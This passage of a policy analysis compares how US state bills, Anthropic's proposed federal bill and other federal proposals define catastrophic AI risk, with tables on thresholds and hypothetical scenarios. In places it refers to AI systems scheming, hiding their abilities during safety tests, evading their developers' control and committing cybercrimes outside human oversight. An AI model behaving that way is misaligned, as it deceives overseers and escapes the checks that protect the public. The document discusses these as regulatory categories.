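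The framework defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will materially contribute to "significant death, injury, or damage". This wording follows the opening of SB 53's definition but omits its numbers. A footnote recommends a definition in line with SB 53's, so Anthropic was probably summarizing California's text rather than proposing a vaguer definition.

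The framework's duties cover four categories of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. Anthropic chose them because the harm could be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. It expected the list to change as models improve. Developers would test for each category, publish the results and have an outside evaluator review their conclusions.

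The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state laws' cutoff, if their developers have more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Representative Cusack's amendment in Massachusetts has the same two financial tests.

On blocking models, Anthropic offered lawmakers a range of options. A government agency could act in any of four situations:

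- The developer has not published the required reports or completed the required evaluation.
- The evaluator is unqualified or too close to the developer.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four categories, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to seek these remedies in court. Temporary orders would be available if a catastrophe was imminent, but other remedies would not require imminent danger.

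### Which of SB 53's pathways survive

The October draft was much narrower. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk above one of the two thresholds, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The risk also had to come from one of three causes.

| SB 53's pathways | June framework | October draft |
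|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Biological weapons only | Biological weapons only |
| Cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight | Offensive cyber operations | Cyberattack |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight | Missing | Missing |
| Evading the control of its developer or user | Loss of control | Evading its developer's control |
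| Not in SB 53 | Automated research and development | Not a ground for blocking |

The draft's list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model were about to help someone release nerve gas in a subway station, the government could not use the procedure to block it, however many people might die. Anthropic had a reason to concentrate on biology in June, since each extra category means more testing. That reason doesn't apply to an emergency power, because adding chemical weapons to the list would not burden developers until one of their models posed such a threat.

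Crimes that a model carries out on its own are also missing. If a model stole $2 billion because its user told it to, it would not be evading its developer's control in the ordinary sense, so the theft would count only if it was also a cyberattack.

The draft may cover more cyberattacks than SB 53, which covers only those that a model carries out largely by itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes the threat as "AI-powered or -enabled", which would include a gang using a model to write its malware. It is less clear whether the draft covers a model that helps someone make a weapon. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, refers to a model "creating or releasing" a biological weapon. Models are more likely to give advice than to build a weapon themselves, so the provision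 would achieve little unless it also covered such help.

The press coverage did not make clear whether the draft kept the single-incident rule. Anthropic later said it had taken the threshold directly from California law, which could mean the whole test or just the two numbers. Reports also differed slightly on the casualty figure. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) gave it as more than 50 people, while TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) had "more than 50" in its headline and "50 or more" in the article.

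### How the government would block a model

TechSpot and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe the main steps:

1. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department periodically examines the developer and its frontier models. The developer may pay the evaluator, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of the listed kind, it must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
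3. The department petitions the federal district court in Washington, D.C. It must present its own detailed case that the model poses the risk, separate from the evaluator's findings.
4. A judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge must also consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, to users and to the public.
5. If the case succeeds, the court orders the block. No other federal agency or official may suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

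Under the draft, the evaluator's finding only alerts the Commerce Department, whereas under the June framework, a finding of significant catastrophic risk could by itself entitle the agency to seek a remedy.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same two numbers, but suspension comes first and argument afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could keep the model running while officials prepared their petition and the judge considered it, unless the court granted a temporary order.

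### Why the same number is easy to meet in one law and hard in another

Suppose a developer's tests suggest a 1-in-500 chance that, within a year, its model will help someone start an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. Under SB 53, the developer would struggle to call that risk immaterial, so it would have to explain in its published documents how it is managing it. Writing that explanation takes some staff time, and a cautious company would probably include the risk even if it doubted the estimate.

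Under the October draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the epidemic was imminent, even though the developer itself estimated the chance of one at 1 in 500. The judge might well refuse. The possible death toll is 200 times the threshold in both SB 53 and the draft, but the draft requires the risk to be imminent, while SB 53 requires it to be material.

A developer unsure whether an accident would kill 30 people or 60 can still write about the risk, but the same doubt gives a judge a reason to reject the government's petition to block a model, because the government has to prove that the harm would exceed the threshold. Predicting casualties that precisely before an attack is close to impossible unless the likely toll is far above or far below 50.

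The number also has different consequences under SB 53 and the draft for smaller disasters. If a model is likely to cause an accident that kills 40 people, SB 53 lets its developer leave that risk out of its catastrophic-risk reports. The developer would still have to report the accident afterwards if it involved a loss of control. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not get an order blocking the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

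A lower number would mean longer reports under SB 53 and more power to stop models under Anthropic's draft. Anthropic has also supported the deployment ban in Illinois's SB 3261, which used the same numbers and did not require the danger to be imminent.

### The dispute over the blocking procedure

The draft would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim, writing for the AI newsletter Transformer, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Nathan Calvin of Encode made a similar point about courts and wrote that the draft made him "viscerally angry".

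Calvin's argument is mostly about what states might do later, because none of the three enacted state laws lets officials block a model for being too dangerous. The draft would rule out the kind of injunction that Michigan's HB 4668 would allow. It might also prevent courts from granting similar orders under older laws that do not mention AI.

Calvin also objected that the judge must consider the harm of blocking a model but is not told to consider the harm of leaving it available. The rest of the test partly addresses this, because a judge who reaches that stage has already found an imminent risk to more than 50 people. Judges also usually weigh the harm on both sides when deciding whether to grant an injunction. Still, the instruction gives a developer an argument even after the government has proved its case. A company could admit that its model might soon help kill 60 people and still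 argue that an order would cost it billions of dollars and disrupt hospitals that rely on the model.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics in a statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) answered point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that officials never do. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent dangers from chemicals or in workplaces.

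The workplace comparison supports the critics' position more than Anthropic's. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Secretary of Labor can ask a federal court to stop an imminent danger, and a risk of death or serious physical harm to one worker can be enough. Mowshowitz pointed out that the court can issue a temporary order before the employer receives notice. He wanted AI handled the same way, with the government taking a model down first and arguing about it later, because some AI disasters could not be undone.

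Anthropic has reasons to fear that kind of power. LawAI, the think tank where Charlie Bullock works, called the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model a "de facto licensing regime". Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court for blacklisting it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Hashim thought the draft showed Anthropic protecting itself from a capricious government. Mowshowitz agreed that abuse was a serious danger and thought the Fable order had damaged relations with US allies, but he concluded that Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

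It is unclear how well the draft would protect Anthropic from another such order. Cimino wrote that the procedure "doesn't replace" export controls or the government's other national security powers. If that is right, the Commerce Department could repeat what it did to Fable 5 without going to a judge. If the draft removes those powers, its thresholds matter far more, because a court petition would be the only way to suspend a model. The draft's ban on action by other agencies does not resolve this, because the Commerce Department itself imposed the export controls.

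Bullock criticized the rules for evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves without meeting any standard or obtaining a license. He predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". He expects the same race to the bottom in Illinois, but at the federal level it could also keep the government from learning about an imminent catastrophe. As Mowshowitz noted, an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

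Anthropic's framework had warned in June that developers might shop for lenient evaluators, and it suggested licenses, government ratings and random assignment as remedies. The draft included none of the standards or licensing that might have enforced them.

Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including good provisions on company security and ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research. Those provisions matter because a model can break out of a test environment without causing anywhere near 50 deaths.

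### The dispute over the casualty number

Much of the press coverage was about the number itself. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, described a model "poised to kill more than 50 people" and left out serious injuries and the $1 billion alternative. TechSpot joked that a model causing $999 million in damage and killing 49 people apparently wasn't a problem. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics accused the proposal of letting technology companies dictate "acceptable body counts".

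SB 53 had contained the same number for more than a year, and the reported objections to similar state bills were about other things. One reason for the change is surely that an AI company was now proposing the number. Another is that the number would now limit what the government may stop in advance, and the accusation is stronger against such a limit than against a rule on what a company must disclose.

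It is still exaggerated. A developer whose model killed 40 people could face lawsuits, because the draft preserved state common law on liability. Any emergency power also needs some limit, or an official could suspend a widely used model over a single minor injury. But that limit can be a serious and imminent danger, with no minimum number of victims, as in the workplace safety law.

Cimino answered that Anthropic had taken the threshold from California law and that it "does not absolve companies of liability". He conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" and make the national standard as strong as possible, but he did not propose another number. He is right that the number comes from California law, but that doesn't address its new use as a condition for blocking a model.

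Mowshowitz saw the thresholds as an old compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. He thought complaints that they were too high had always been valid, and that the break-in at Hugging Face was now a real example of the problem. As far as is known, that attack injured nobody, and there was no sign of damage near $1 billion. The Commerce Department could have argued from it that the same agents might soon do something worse, but it would have had to convince a judge that the next incident was both imminent and far larger.

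### Preemption and the promised revision

The draft would have preempted state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI. Hashim expected this to displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. According to Stanciuc, laws on child safety and civil rights would have stayed in place.

This is hard to reconcile with the June framework, in which Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress first enacted a federal system at least as rigorous as "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". The draft left out evaluator licensing and made it difficult to block a model, so it did not meet Anthropic's condition for preemption.

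It would also have made the rules hard to change. Hashim noted that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and that with the state laws gone, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that if Congress preempts many state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

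Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He wanted to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the draft translated the framework for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. He offered only to discuss the burden of proof and the thresholds further.

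No revised draft appears to have become public by early December 2026.

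## Federal proposals that define catastrophic harm differently or not at all

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Apart from the FRONTIER Act, its June draft and Anthropic's draft, the main federal proposals on catastrophic AI risk have no known threshold of deaths or damage. Some list dangers, such as a model escaping control. Senators negotiating a bill that September discussed a general duty to take reasonable care. The White House has tried to override state laws without defining the harm they address, and has let security officials decide in secret which models need attention.

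### Kinds of danger: the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

On September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill with a very different definition. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy to collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". An incident qualifies if it involves any of these:

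- a "loss-of-control scenario"
- a "risk of weaponization" by a hostile foreign power, a designated terrorist group or any other U.S. adversary
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
- a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- "scheming behavior", meaning that an AI system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do
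- an attempt at any of the above

The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, but it uses the same cutoff as the state laws, 10^26 computing operations, to decide which models the program covers.

The loss-of-control item is the broadest. It has seven forms, and only the last, a catch-all for unpredictable behavior, requires that the behavior be "harmful to humanity". Another form covers a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which describes many everyday software mistakes. Despite this breadth, the list would miss some disasters that California's SB 53 covers.

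| Event | Within SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk? | An adverse AI incident under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer service agent gives a $40 refund it had no authority to give | No | Yes, as loss of control |
| A model hides its abilities during a safety test | Not by itself | Yes, as scheming |
| A gang has a model write malware, then directs an attack that does $2 billion in damage to a power company | No, because people directed the attack | Yes, as a threat to critical infrastructure |
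| A model gives a poisoner with no political aims expert help with a nerve agent that injures 60 people | Yes | Perhaps only if the model broke its developer's rules |

A list of behaviors makes sense for a testing program because testers can observe warning signs in the laboratory, such as a model hiding its abilities, long before the model harms anyone. With a casualty threshold, testers would also have to estimate from each test result how many people might die if the model behaved the same way outside the laboratory.

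Hawley and Blumenthal also had a reason to put off choosing a number. One stated purpose of the program is to let Congress regulate "on the basis of empirical testing". Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any certification or licensing rules. Testing could show which dangers are most likely, but not how many deaths the law should call a catastrophe. That is a judgment about what society will accept, and legislators could make it without waiting for test results.

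The breadth of the list would cause a problem even for research. The department would have to measure each model's likelihood of causing an adverse incident, which is close to 100 percent if a single unauthorized refund counts as one. Officials would have to invent their own scale of severity to distinguish a dangerous model from one that makes minor mistakes. They could, for example, grade incidents from minor to extreme instead of setting a single cutoff, but the bill doesn't require them to.

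As the bill is written, this vagueness would have little effect on developers, because a developer that cooperated could deploy its model however badly the tests went. The bill would bar developers from deploying a model unless they take part in the program and hand over the code, training data and model weights that the department requests. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. Developers would face more uncertainty about timing, since the bill doesn't specify how long testing may last or when a developer has participated enough.

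The definition would matter far more if Congress later based licensing on it, because an official could then refuse a license to almost any model. It would also matter more if Congress used it for incident reporting. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted by Biometric Update, called testing before deployment important but "not enough", and wanted lawmakers to add adverse-event reporting. If that reporting used the Hawley-Blumenthal list, developers would have to report many trivial errors. California avoids this by counting loss of control only when someone is killed or injured, though that leaves out serious near misses.

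The bill has no preemption clause, so the state laws and their numbers would stay in force beside it.

### How Senator Blackburn's draft lost its catastrophic-risk section

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, initially tried to combine California's approach with Hawley and Blumenthal's. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, one section of the December 2025 version of her bill would have made "large frontier developers" write protocols for managing "catastrophic risk", publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. Developers and their employees could have reported "critical safety incidents" anonymously. Another section would have set up the Energy Department program on adverse AI incidents.

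The first of these sections uses many of SB 53's terms. The summary gives no threshold, though the bill may well have used California's numbers too. Blackburn also proposed to preempt state rules on frontier developers "related to the management of catastrophic risk", much as SB 53 preempts such rules by California's cities and counties. The size of the harm in the definition would then have determined how much power the states lost. A White House office would have reviewed the section every year and recommended updates. If the definition was in that section, its thresholds would have been regularly reviewed, which California's are not.

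The version that the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn summarized in March 2026 under the same title no longer has a section on catastrophic risk or a clause preempting state rules on it. It keeps the Energy Department program, which covers adverse AI incidents such as "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries". This summary gives no severity threshold either. The office's announcement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does not explain the cuts. It promises "one federal rulebook" to replace the patchwork of state laws, but it is hard to see how the draft would displace SB 53 or the RAISE Act without the preemption clause.

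Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) describes the draft as 291 pages long and its preemption as more limited than the White House wanted. The draft expressly does not preempt generally applicable laws, and only some of its parts override state rules on the subjects those parts cover.

The draft deals with harm mainly in two other ways, neither of which requires a numerical threshold. The first is a duty of care, under which developers must prevent "foreseeable harm to users". This covers a teenager whom a chatbot encourages to self-harm, but it suits catastrophes poorly because most victims of a chemical attack would not be users of the model involved. The second is liability, which would let the Attorney General, state attorneys general and private citizens sue over a defective AI product that caused anything from death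 to reputational injury. The same rules would apply to a lawsuit over one death or 500, which avoids the odd result in Illinois's SB 3444, where one more death could have protected the developer. But lawsuits come after the harm, and few companies could pay for a disaster with thousands of victims.

Much of the criticism of the draft concerned copyright and the Energy Department program. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objected that the department would have 90 days and no new money to build a program that duplicates the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also argued that handing over model weights would give hackers another target, and cited 159 successful intrusions into Energy Department systems between 2010 and 2014.

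That objection is stronger because the draft has no severity threshold. The department could ask for the weights of any model above the computing cutoff, even if no one had shown that the model might cause a catastrophe. If officials first had to identify a risk of some minimum severity, they would collect fewer weights. But they might also miss dangers that only a close look at the model would reveal, which is presumably why the senators wanted access.

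### The Senate talks on a duty of care

The Senate came closest to a bipartisan bill in September 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce one the following week. The negotiators were Republican majority leader John Thune, Texas Republican and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

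They had reasons to hurry. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned, partly because people building AI believed it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. AI stocks fell on September 14 after leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development. That day, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, described what the negotiators were considering:

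- The Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove that they were taking "reasonable" steps to prevent harm.
- The Secretary could send government auditors to test the products.
- The government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, with federal courts involved and a right for companies to challenge the decision.
- States could not enforce their own laws on "certain risks" posed by AI models.

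The talks reportedly centered on biological and nuclear threats. Thune spoke of "more consequential threats" and Klobuchar of the "greatest risks", so both had a minimum level of harm in mind, but neither gave a number. Rozen could not determine what would count as reasonable.

Courts have used a standard of reasonable care in negligence cases for well over a century. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known account of it in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under his test, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause.

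Under this formula, an AI developer's duty of care grows with the danger, whereas a threshold of more than 50 victims excludes smaller disasters. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a disaster by 1 in 1,000, and each life is valued at $10 million. If the disaster would kill 40 people, the developer should install the safeguard as long as it costs less than $400,000. If it would kill 60, the limit is $600,000.

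A duty of care therefore avoids critics' complaint about Anthropic's draft, that the law seems to tolerate any harm below the threshold. The duty also changes with the technology. A safeguard that is experimental this year may be standard practice in two years, and a developer that still lacks it will then look careless, even though the law has not changed.

The drawback is that a developer can't know in advance whether it has done enough. Hand's formula requires an estimate of the probability of harm, and there is hardly any history of AI disasters to base one on. A casualty threshold would remove only part of this uncertainty, since developers under SB 53 must also guess how probable a risk must be to count as "material." But the threshold does limit which harms they have to consider. An undefined duty to prevent "harm" might extend to deepfakes or lost jobs, and the Secretary could demand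 proof of precautions against all of them.

The case for a numerical threshold is strongest when officials would have the power to block a model, given the government's improvised use of export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 that June. The Senate negotiators were discussing judicial review as a different limit on officials, but a judge who had only the word "unsafe" to apply would have little basis for overruling the Commerce Department.

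They would also have needed a definition for preemption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the proposal as overriding state AI laws, while Rozen says it would override only laws on certain risks. If the bill named only biological and nuclear threats, California could probably still have enforced SB 53 on cyberattacks and loss of control, and developers would have had to split one risk assessment between two regulators.

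A list that short would also have missed the incidents that worried people. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies wrote about models that had escaped human oversight and committed "cybersecurity crimes" over the summer. The groups asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies.

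The letter's signatories wanted a federal "floor", which would let states add stricter rules, but the letter did not ask for a casualty threshold. A mismatch between federal and state definitions matters less with a floor, because state laws would still apply to whatever the federal law did not cover. Developers, however, would have to follow several sets of rules, and avoiding that was a large part of the industry's interest in a federal law.

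Trump said on September 14 that existing law already gave the government adequate tools. Rozen took this to suggest that the president would not sign a bill with new rules. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz told them that there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. "I'm frustrated by that", he added. Cruz also blocked a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board.

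Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published her own framework on October 7. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) announces six principles for addressing "catastrophic risks and other AI harms". Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasized the role of federal testing. The announcement treats catastrophic risk as one AI harm among several, so Cantwell may want a broader law than the one Thune and Klobuchar described. A bill would have to define the boundary between catastrophic and other harms, at least if the two carried different duties, but a set of principles can leave it open.

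No text of a Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar bill appears to have been public by early December. If the text is released, the words after "reasonable steps to prevent" will show whether the senators chose California's definition, a shorter list of threats or a general duty.

### Overriding state law without defining the harm

In the spring of 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier AI law, House Republicans proposed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with some exceptions. The clause did not distinguish between kinds of harm, so it applied to laws on chatbots for children as well as laws on catastrophic risks such as nerve gas. In the Senate, it became a condition on federal broadband money. On July 1, the Senate voted 99-1 for an amendment by Senator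 Blackburn to remove it.

That clause did not need to define catastrophic harm because its supporters objected to the number of state laws, whatever their subject. There is an argument for writing preemption this broadly. If Congress preempted only state laws on catastrophic risk, state legislators could pass much the same rules with a threshold of 40 people or a different list of dangers, and developers would still face different rules in different states. Courts would also spend years deciding which laws were preempted.

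But the clause's breadth also united opponents who had little else in common. A senator who did not care about frontier models might still care about deepfakes of musicians or chatbots that talk to children. The vote does not show what the Senate thinks of catastrophic-risk laws, since the clause never singled them out. The FRONTIER Act's preemption, which relies partly on a numerical definition, gives most senators with those other concerns no reason to object.

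Trump returned to the subject by executive order on December 11, 2025. The order was one in a series that began in January, when he revoked President Joe Biden's AI order (Mayer Brown, *President Trump Issues Executive Order*, 2025). Biden's order had defined dangerous models as those that could make it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. These risks are close to SB 53's three pathways, but Biden's definition set no threshold for the number of victims. The revocation left the federal government without a definition before California and New York enacted theirs.

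The December order did not supply a new definition of catastrophic harm. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Secretary of Commerce to identify "onerous" ones. States with onerous laws can lose some of their broadband money, a form of pressure the Senate had given up in July. The order exempts some subjects, including child safety and the states' own use of AI, from the preemption law that White House advisers were to propose. Catastrophic risk is not among the exempt subjects, although the advisers could add others.

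An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order could not directly change SB 53's definition. It pressures states through uncertainty, because it does not define "onerous" but requires the Secretary of Commerce to list state laws that may unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information. SB 53 consists largely of disclosure duties, so a state that copied it could not tell whether the Commerce Department would treat the copy as a modest safety law or a violation of free speech.

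That discretion helps the administration by letting officials judge a law by its actual burden, which depends more on deadlines, penalties and paperwork than on the harm the law mentions. A numerical threshold of harm would have made the order easier for states to follow. If the president had, for example, exempted laws limited to risks of more than 50 deaths, as he exempted child safety laws, state legislators would have known what they could safely pass, but the White House would have lost some of its leverage over bills like Utah's HB 286.

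The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the recommendations that followed in March, has the same gap. It asks Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and not to create a new federal rulemaking body. The closest it comes to addressing catastrophic harm is asking that security agencies understand frontier models and "any associated national security considerations". Those considerations clearly include help with a biological weapon. They might not include a $2 billion theft by a model acting on its own, which California's definition would cover but a national security agency might treat as an ordinary crime.

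Two of the recommendations would limit the states' role much more than a definition like SB 53's would. States could not regulate AI development, and they could not penalize developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The June House draft later included a three-year version of the first limit. SB 53 fines developers for their own failures to publish or follow a framework, so it might survive the second limit if that were the only one. The second limit would block a state law that punished a developer because a terrorist had used its model, no matter how many people the attack killed.

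### Leaving the line to officials

Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, contains a threshold for "covered frontier models", but the threshold is not public. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine how capable a model must be to qualify. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency has the central role in that process, in consultation with other security officials. Agencies then had to design a voluntary framework for deploying these models securely.

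The order's threshold is based on what a model can do, while SB 53's is based on how much harm might follow from it. Capability is easier to test. An evaluator can run a model against a practice network and record whether it breaks in, but can only guess how many people would be hurt if it broke into a real hospital's network. A capability test would also work better than a count of computing operations as training becomes more efficient, because it would catch a small model that had learned to hack as well as a large one.

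However, the order covers only one kind of danger, so a model that excels at designing pathogens but is mediocre at hacking might never become a covered frontier model.

Keeping the test secret is plausibly justified, because publishing it would reveal to hostile governments which attacks American officials fear most, and perhaps which ones they can't yet defend against. Developers could also train a model to score just below a published threshold. A casualty threshold like California's carries neither risk, because knowing that a law applies at 51 victims doesn't help anyone attack a network.

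Outsiders can't check the government's decisions when designation is classified. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that classified designation may limit transparency and let the government widen or narrow its review "without public notice or consultation". If officials raised the threshold to spare a favored company, its competitors and Congress as a whole might not find out. A company that disagrees with its designation can decline to take part while the framework remains voluntary, but if Congress made it mandatory, the company would need a way to contest a test it may not be allowed to see.

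The AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill from U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposes a more open form of delegation. It would have a cabinet secretary issue regulations with "capability or other thresholds" to identify models and developers that could pose "significant risks" to national security or public safety. Agencies normally publish proposed regulations and take comments on them, so developers would see the thresholds before they applied and could object. The secretary could also change the thresholds without waiting for Congress.

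Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote a bill on the same subject in July, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), to improve the tracking of "security and safety incidents and risks". A casualty threshold is of limited use for tracking incidents because investigators also learn from near misses, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

Moran's bill still leaves open how large a "significant" risk is. One secretary might set the thresholds to cover any model that could help kill a single person, while another might cover only models that could start a war. Congress could limit that discretion without writing a technical test into law by fixing the size of the harm and letting officials decide which capabilities make it possible, with updates as models improve. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this approach, with fixed harm thresholds and adjustable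 cutoffs for models and developers.

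## How far the definitions agree, in wording and in use

The three enacted state laws define catastrophic risk in the same words. The other main texts share parts of that definition, usually the numbers, but apply them to different events and tie them to different legal powers.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Single-incident rule | Harm pathways | Main duty or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
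| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Expert-level weapons help; autonomous cyberattack or listed crime; evading control | Disclosure; also audits in Illinois |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No | Creation or use of a weapon; autonomous crime | Ban on deployment |
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No | Nearly the same as the RAISE Act of June 2025 | Immunity from lawsuits |
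| Michigan HB 4668 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Refers to "an incident" | Creation and release of a weapon; cyberattack, including help with one; crime with limited human intervention | Disclosure, audits, injunctions |
| Massachusetts Senate bill | 50 or more | $1 billion or more | Yes | Same as SB 53 | Disclosure |
| House draft, June 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No | Close to SB 53 | Disclosure, outside assessment |
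| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Close to SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons | Disclosure, outside assessment, emergency orders, preemption |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Unclear | Biological weapon; cyberattack; evading the developer's control | Court order blocking a model |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No number | No number | No | Loss of control, weaponization, threats to infrastructure, scheming and others | Federal testing |

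### Four scenarios

Suppose a developer's tests suggest a foreseeable and material risk of each of the four events below. Whether each risk counts then depends on the rest of the definition.

| Text | Chemical release: 3 dead, 57 seriously injured | Three linked autonomous cyberattacks costing $400 million each | A person builds a cyber weapon with a model's help: $2 billion in damage | A model's error cuts share prices by $5 billion |
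|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Yes, if the help was expert-level | Only if they are one incident | No | No |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Michigan HB 4668 | No | Unclear | Yes, if the help made it substantially easier | No |
| House draft, June 2026 | Probably, if the help was not publicly available | Yes | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if the help was not publicly available | Only if they are one incident | Yes, if the help was not publicly available | No |
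| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | No | Unclear | Probably | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Depends on who released it | Probably | Depends on the attacker and the target | Probably |

The 57 serious injuries in the chemical release exceed California's threshold even without the three deaths. The texts that set the threshold at 100 victims do not cover the attack. Neither does Anthropic's draft, because it covers biological weapons but not chemical ones.

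Deciding which injuries are serious is harder, and none of the three state laws defines the term. Nerve agents harm people to very different degrees. After the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, thousands went to hospital, many with mild symptoms such as blurred vision. Suppose ten of the 57 injured people go home the next day and a court decides that their injuries were not serious. The remaining 47 serious injuries and three deaths total exactly 50, which meets the Massachusetts Senate bill's threshold but not California's. The official summary of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the threshold as "50+", but the bill requires more than 50.

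The cyberattacks cost $1.2 billion together, so whether they meet the state laws' definitions depends on whether they were a "single incident". A court might well see one incident if the same agents used the same software flaw against three companies in one weekend, but three attacks on unrelated targets over six months would look like three incidents. The laws include no test for distinguishing these cases.

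In insurance disputes, large sums can depend on such a question. After September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers disputed whether two planes hitting two towers were one "occurrence" or two. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, depending on the wording of the policies.

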